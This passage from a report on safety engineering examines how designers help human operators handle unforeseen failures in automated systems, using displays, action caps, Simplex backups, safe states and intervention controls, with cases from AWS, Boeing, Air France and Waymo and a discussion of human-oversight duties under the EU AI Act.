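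For the water tank, the most useful constraint is that the flow in must equal the flow out plus any change in the amount stored. If the pump delivers 64 litres a minute, the plant draws 60 and the level is steady, 4 litres a minute are going somewhere else. An alarm on the pump flow alone missed a leak of this size, because normal changes in demand were larger. Comparing the flows and the tank level accounts for demand, so it can reveal the leak if the flow meters are accurate enough. It would also reveal the loss from a valve left open or an unauthorised connection, even if no designer had thought of either.

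Vicente and Rasmussen organise the constraints in an "abstraction hierarchy", which describes the same system at several levels. For an industrial plant there are usually five:

1. The purpose of the system, such as supplying the plant without flooding it.
2. The flows of mass and energy, including the water balance.
3. The general functions, such as pumping and storage.
4. The components and their capacities, including the pump's limit of 100 litres a minute.
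5. The appearance and location of each component.

An operator who sees the water balance fail can work down the levels and look only at parts that carry water. The operator can also go up a level to see what a part is for. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies in which programmers, electronics repairers and nuclear operators solved problems roughly this way, starting with functions and then narrowing the search to components.

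The operator also has to take in the information quickly. In an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, people estimated sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Arithmetic gave exactly right answers more often, but its errors were spread more than ten times as widely, because a slip could produce an answer that was far off. Ecological displays therefore turn constraints into shapes where possible. A designer might draw the flows in and out as two bars joined by a line that tilts when the flows differ.

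The best available test used a full-scale simulator of a boiling water reactor. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) compared three sets of displays with six licensed crews from a matching plant. One was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, another added small trend graphs and other improvements, and the third was ecological. Plant procedures could resolve only half of the scenarios. An expert watched the crews and scored their actions against solutions written in advance.

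The ecological displays had a clear advantage only in scenarios without a procedure, and only in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm. In the 30 to 40 minutes after it, when crews were dealing with the problem, the three sets of displays performed about equally well, although the theory had predicted an advantage for the ecological displays there too. Catherine Burns, who took part in the study, and her colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how well the operators understood the state of the plant.

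This is encouraging, because operators most need help to notice something unexpected before the first alarm. But the evidence is thin. Only six of the 36 runs combined the ecological displays with a scenario that had no procedure. The researchers had helped to design the displays they were testing, and the expert could presumably see which ones a crew was using. The "unanticipated" events were new to the operators, but someone had to invent each one and write a model solution to it.

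Ecological displays depend on good sensors. In laboratory tests, people diagnosed faults best with an ecological display, but only when the plant had plenty of instruments. A display can also mislead operators when a sensor is missing. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve's indicator light went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, even though the valve had stuck open. And no display can include a constraint that engineers have misunderstood, such as how cracks grew in an old 737.

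Software has fewer natural laws to display, but it does have rules. Amazon, for example, could have required that DynamoDB's name always have at least one address. A program that rejected any change breaking this rule would have stopped the deletion, whichever combination of events had led to it. Such rules are much harder to state for a driverless car near roadworks or an AI agent writing code, where what counts as correct depends on other people's intentions.

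### Limiting what the controller can do

Designers can limit the damage from a controller's mistakes even when they cannot prevent the mistakes. After the outage, AWS decided to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

Suppose a service has 100 machines and needs 60 to meet demand, and the health checks report that 70 are broken. Without a cap, the load balancer removes all 70, leaving 30. With a cap of 20 removals, it leaves 80 in service and spreads the traffic evenly over them.

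| | Requests answered without a cap | Requests answered with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| The reports are false and every machine works | 50% | 100% |
| The reports are true and 70 machines are broken | 50% | 38% |

The cap does harm when the reports are true, because some traffic still goes to broken machines. But it helps so much when they are false that it is worth having if more than one in five reports of mass failure is a false alarm. The designers only have to judge whether losing 70 machines at once is less likely than a fault in the checks, without predicting what might corrupt the health reports.

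Boeing's repair of the 737 MAX used the same principle. The new MCAS software compares two sensors instead of relying on one, and stays off if they disagree by too much. It also acts only once each time the aircraft's angle to the air becomes too steep, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't counteract it by pulling back on the control column. These two limits would protect the aircraft even if both sensors were wrong in the same way.

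Sometimes, however, the correct action is large and sudden. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because they worried about false alarms. They had also limited how hard the car could brake. If braking within that limit could not prevent a crash, the car would slow gradually and sound a warning for the safety driver, who in this case had not been watching the road. Designers who limit a controller's actions must therefore judge whether it is worse for it to do too much or too little, and that judgement can be wrong in a situation nobody considered.

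### A simple backup for a complex controller

A fixed cap applies all the time, including when the controller is right. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, intervenes only near a boundary. It combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify with a simple backup that engineers can check thoroughly. A small decision program chooses between them. An automatic trolley that must not hit a warehouse wall illustrates how it works:

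1. The engineers define the boundary, which in this case is the wall.
2. They build a backup that does nothing except brake, and verify that it slows the trolley by at least 2 metres per second every second.
3. They calculate where the backup can still succeed. A trolley moving at 4 metres per second needs 4 metres to stop.
4. They allow for the worst that could happen between checks. If the decision program checks every half second, the trolley could first speed up to 4.5 metres per second and travel 2.1 metres. It would then need another 5.1 metres to stop.
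5. The decision program therefore leaves the complex controller in charge while the trolley is more than 7.2 metres from the wall, and switches to the backup at that distance.

The complex controller may have mistaken the wall for a doorway, received a bad map or contained a programming error. The backup's calculation is the same in each case, so it also works for causes that nobody has thought of. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify in ways they could not verify the complex controller, much like the earlier program that shuts down a reactor at a set temperature.

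The engineers' assumptions still have to be true. If oil on the floor halves the braking, a trolley that has sped up to 4.5 metres per second will hit the wall at about 3.2. The engineers could allow for this with a larger margin, but the backup would then take over more often, and the warehouse would lose some of the benefit of the better controller.

Sha's practical example was the Boeing 777, whose flight controls include a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-tested control laws of the 747. The US Air Force uses a similar idea on F-16 fighters, except that the backup protects against the pilot's mistakes. Software continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the point where it could no longer avoid the ground, the software rolls it upright and pulls up. It waits until then so that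 it rarely interferes with normal flying. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness.

These systems work because they can measure the boundary using altitude, distance and a map of the ground. A backup could keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes only if it recognised the closure, which the main software had failed to do. Designers could use novelty detection to trigger the backup, but the backup would then fail whenever the detector missed a new situation. A simple backup is more useful against collisions, because a separate distance sensor can detect an object ahead without identifying it.

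### Somewhere safe to go

A backup needs a safe state in which to put the system. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically. The operator then does not have to understand the fault before the danger is over. For example, a lift that stops between floors is inconvenient, but its passengers can wait for an engineer.

Some states are safe only while something else keeps working. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as their designers intended. But nuclear fuel continues to give off heat after the chain reaction stops, at first several per cent of the reactor's full output. The plant needed power to remove that heat, and the tsunami knocked out the power. Designers of a safe state therefore have to consider how long it would last without electricity, communications or staff. They also have to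 consider what would happen if many machines entered it together, as hundreds of Waymo's cars did when they stopped in San Francisco during the power cut.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Bainbridge says such a process has to be stabilised instead, and asks whether a person or a machine should do it. Airbus's designers provided a series of fallback modes in which the flight computers give the pilots progressively less protection as sensors fail. These modes keep the aircraft flyable with very little information. But on the Air France flight, the fallback made the aircraft harder to fly just as the crew lost their airspeed readings.

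Another approach is to find a condition that is safe for a few minutes. If the Air France pilots had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have stayed close to level flight while they worked out the problem. Pilots learn standard settings for this purpose. Some newer airliners can also estimate their speed from other sensors when the usual measurements fail, which gives the crew more time before they have to fly without a speed reading.

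Designers can sometimes add a safe state to a machine that lacks one. Cirrus light aircraft carry a parachute large enough to lower the whole aircraft to the ground. The manufacturer credits it with saving more than 200 people in emergencies that included engine failures, disorientation in cloud and collisions. The pilot can pull the handle without knowing what went wrong. But the parachute needs some height to open, and an airliner is far too heavy for such a system.

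### Time and the power to undo

Most systems have no parachute, but designers can give operators longer to respond. In the example of the leaking tank, an alarm on the water level sounds at minute 60. If the leak keeps growing at the same rate, the tank is empty at about minute 103, so the operator has 43 minutes. There are two obvious ways to extend this:

| Design | Alarm | Tank empty | Time to respond |
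|---|---|---|---|
| Original tank, alarm on the level | Minute 60 | Minute 103 | 43 minutes |
| Tank with twice the capacity, alarm on the level | Minute 68 | Minute 129 | 61 minutes |
| Original tank, alarm when 5 litres a minute are missing | Minute 5 | Minute 103 | 98 minutes |

Earlier detection gains 55 minutes here, whereas the bigger tank gains 18. But the bigger tank helps even if the alarm fails, and it would also help if the water supply were interrupted. A bigger tank would be a bad idea if it held something poisonous. Chemical engineers try to keep stocks of dangerous materials small so that less can leak.

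Bainbridge adds that people can sometimes gain time with a response practised until it is automatic, such as holding standard settings after losing airspeed. She notes that this requires frequent practice in a realistic simulator. Designers must also understand failures well enough to cover every category, which limits the method's use in unanticipated situations.

Designers can also make actions reversible. Amazon's clean-up routine deleted old plans permanently. If it had marked them first and waited a day to delete them, the old plan would probably have stayed live for a short time, until an Enactor replaced it with a newer one. The delay would have required some extra storage and made the list of plans longer.

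Adding a way to undo mistakes can create new problems. At Amazon, the pointer meant for reversing bad updates kept the Enactors from repairing the records. The engineers would have been better off if the software could have continued without the pointer. Designers have to consider what happens when an undo feature fails.

Releasing a change gradually keeps most of the system easy to restore. Suppose new software for driverless cars has a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 hours of driving. If the company installs it on 30 cars that each drive 100 hours a week, the chance of seeing the fault in the first week is about 26 per cent. With 300 cars, the chance is about 95 per cent, but the fault can do more damage before anyone reacts. A slow release helps most with faults that are fairly common and cause little harm at first. It cannot reveal a fault that appears only during a flood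 or a citywide power cut unless one happens during the release.

### Designing the intervention itself

An emergency stop ends a process completely, so people may hesitate to use it when restarting is slow or expensive. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues for an option between stopping a machine and letting it run. A person changes what the machine does for a limited time or in a single case, and it then returns to normal.

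His best example is the emergency brake assistant in lorries. Cars joining a motorway may cut in close to a lorry and make it brake needlessly. Some drivers switch the assistant off in such places and forget to switch it back on, which leaves them unprotected. A button that suspended the assistant for a short, fixed time and signalled when it was active again would let the driver prevent the needless braking without the risk of leaving the assistant off.

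Herrmann orders interventions by how much planning they need. The easiest is to pause the machine and let it resume, for example when children walk past a self-parking car. A person can also take over the controls temporarily, or change a threshold or rule for the current case. Harder interventions include trying a change to see what it does, making changes that take effect later, and adjusting several connected processes at once. He derived this order from a theory of how people plan actions, and did not test it. If it is right, the easiest options should be the quickest to reach in a sudden emergency, since startle and unfamiliarity leave operators little capacity for planning.

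He also sets out what the controls should provide:

- Operators need enough information to decide whether to intervene and what the effect would be.
- Everyone affected should be able to see when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control.
- The controls should be as easy to reach as an emergency stop, and people should be able to end an intervention quickly and undo its effects.
- The system should record each intervention and, ideally, the person's reasons, so that the organisation can learn from it.

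Herrmann thinks the organisation should change the machine permanently if people keep intervening in the same way. He also argues that employees will reject a machine's decision only if their organisation backs them.

Automatic resumption suits a known nuisance, such as a car cutting in, better than an unanticipated situation. When Amazon's engineers switched off the load balancers' failover, it had to stay off for four and a half hours. If failover had resumed after one hour, it would have started removing healthy machines again. When nobody understands the problem, it is safer for the controller to remind people that the intervention is still active and let them decide when to end it.

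Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, and that laboratory tests are hard to run because the problems it is meant for are exceptional and difficult to reproduce. His requirements are sensible, but there is no direct evidence of how much they help.

The physical form of the controls can also make intervention easier. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes buttons and switches that move to match the state of the machine. Sound engineers already use sliders that a computer moves but a person can still grab. In a chemical plant, a cover over the emergency stop could open when the process became unstable, drawing the operator's attention to the control they might need.

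The Air France flight illustrates why moving controls might matter. The two sidesticks in an Airbus A330 do not move together, so neither pilot could feel the other's inputs. One pilot pulled back for much of the descent, and the other may not have realised it.

Goedicke and colleagues also suggest buttons that resist or disappear when using them would be unsafe. Such buttons could be dangerous in an unanticipated situation, because the designers' idea of what is unsafe might be wrong. They mention that a person could override the resistance by pressing harder. A control that matters in emergencies should always allow this. So far they have built only early prototypes and have not measured whether the controls improve people's decisions.

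The tools people use to intervene also have to work when the main system is broken, and Amazon's recovery tools did not. Bainbridge reports a suggestion from the 1970s that control rooms should connect their most important displays directly to the sensors and use computer displays only for detail. The modern equivalent is to keep the stop control, the basic readings and the means of contacting colleagues independent of the system that operators may have to stop.

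### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these measures compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires designers to make it possible for people to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and "unexpected performance", interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

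These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the necessary technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

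Article 14 does not directly apply to much of the machinery in this report. The amendment moved industrial machinery to a separate law, which must have equivalent requirements by August 2028. Cars and aircraft also have their own regulations, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for their AI safety components. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI systems intended only for automation, convenience or better performance. However, a great deal can depend on a system built for routine automation, as Amazon's DNS software shows.

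The Act also suits unforeseen situations less well than its mention of unexpected performance suggests. Under the Act, the aim of oversight is to reduce risks from the system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a supplier could comply by preparing for the problems it can list. The stop button also works only if the system has a safe state, and providing one is sometimes the hardest part of the design.

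The Act requires suppliers to help people stay aware that they may rely too much on a machine. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that awareness is unlikely to be enough. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a specialist who complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

Regulators could strengthen the oversight duty by asking for evidence that oversight works. The supplier could plant test cases during realistic shifts and report how many the overseers caught, how quickly, and how many systems each person was watching. The word "effectively" in the Act gives regulators some basis for asking, but the article sets no minimum performance.

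### When there is no time for a person

Some failures happen too fast for any of these interventions. When a process can fail within seconds and without warning, a person who has been watching has no useful advantage over one who has just arrived. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. She thought engineers should not build the process if they can't achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

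Her argument for automatic responses is strong. Suppose a controller completes a million runs a year and ten develop a failure it can't handle. With two seconds to respond, operators rescue one in twenty of these runs, which prevents half an accident a year on average. They also intervene needlessly in 1,000 runs, and one in 500 of these interventions causes an accident, or two a year. Removing the operators would reduce accidents from 11.5 a year to 10. If operators had a minute and could rescue half of the failing runs, keeping them would reduce accidents from 10 a year to 7.

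Some rules for automated driving already follow this reasoning. United Nations rules for systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision generally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. When a crash is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

But an automatic response handles only the dangers its designers planned for, even if they defined those dangers broadly. If a failure is fast and is not one they planned for, neither the machine nor the person will be able to handle it. Bainbridge's advice not to build the process applies most clearly to processes that can fail this way, and it resembles Perrow's conclusion about complex, tightly coupled systems.

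Taken literally, the advice would forbid too much, because nobody can prove that any complex machine is free of fast, unforeseen failures, and the alternative to building it may be worse. Waymo's cars can meet situations that neither their software nor a distant assistant can handle in time, but they have had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers. If that advantage holds, banning them would also lead to deaths. The case for not building is much stronger when a single failure could kill thousands of people, because a good average record does little to justify the risk of an outcome that bad.

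Engineers can often redesign a process so that it no longer needs a response within seconds. At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor's design allowed its power to surge within seconds, and the emergency shutdown briefly made the surge worse. Most other power reactors are designed so that the chain reaction slows as the core overheats. Their operators can still face a serious accident, as at Three Mile Island, but they have minutes or hours to prevent the worst of it.

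People can still make the slower decisions when an automated controller makes the fastest ones. A car can brake by itself in half a second, a human assistant can advise it within a minute, and the company can take the whole fleet off the freeway by the next day. Each slower decision can deal with causes that the faster one missed, if the first failure is survivable and someone learns of it.

The table matches each measure to the unforeseen situations in which it is most useful.

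| Measure | Helps most with | Helps little with |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about a controller's effort | Slow faults that the controller hides by compensating | Sudden faults, or faults that cause no extra effort |
| Ecological displays | New faults that break a known constraint, especially before the first alarm | Dangers that no sensor measures or that engineers have misunderstood |
| Limits on the controller's actions | A controller acting on false information, whatever the cause | Emergencies that need a large, fast action |
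| Simple verified backup (Simplex) | Errors in a complex controller near a measurable boundary | Boundaries the backup cannot recognise, or false assumptions about its own abilities |
| Safe state | Almost any fault, if stopping removes the danger | Aircraft in flight, or many machines stopping at once |
| Spare time and reversible actions | Mistakes that people discover before the harm is permanent | Very fast failures, or faults that stay hidden until a rare event |
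| Well-designed intervention controls | Cases where a person knows something the controller cannot take into account | Problems that nobody notices or understands in time |
| Changing the process or not building it | Fast failures with catastrophic consequences | Cases where the alternative is more dangerous |
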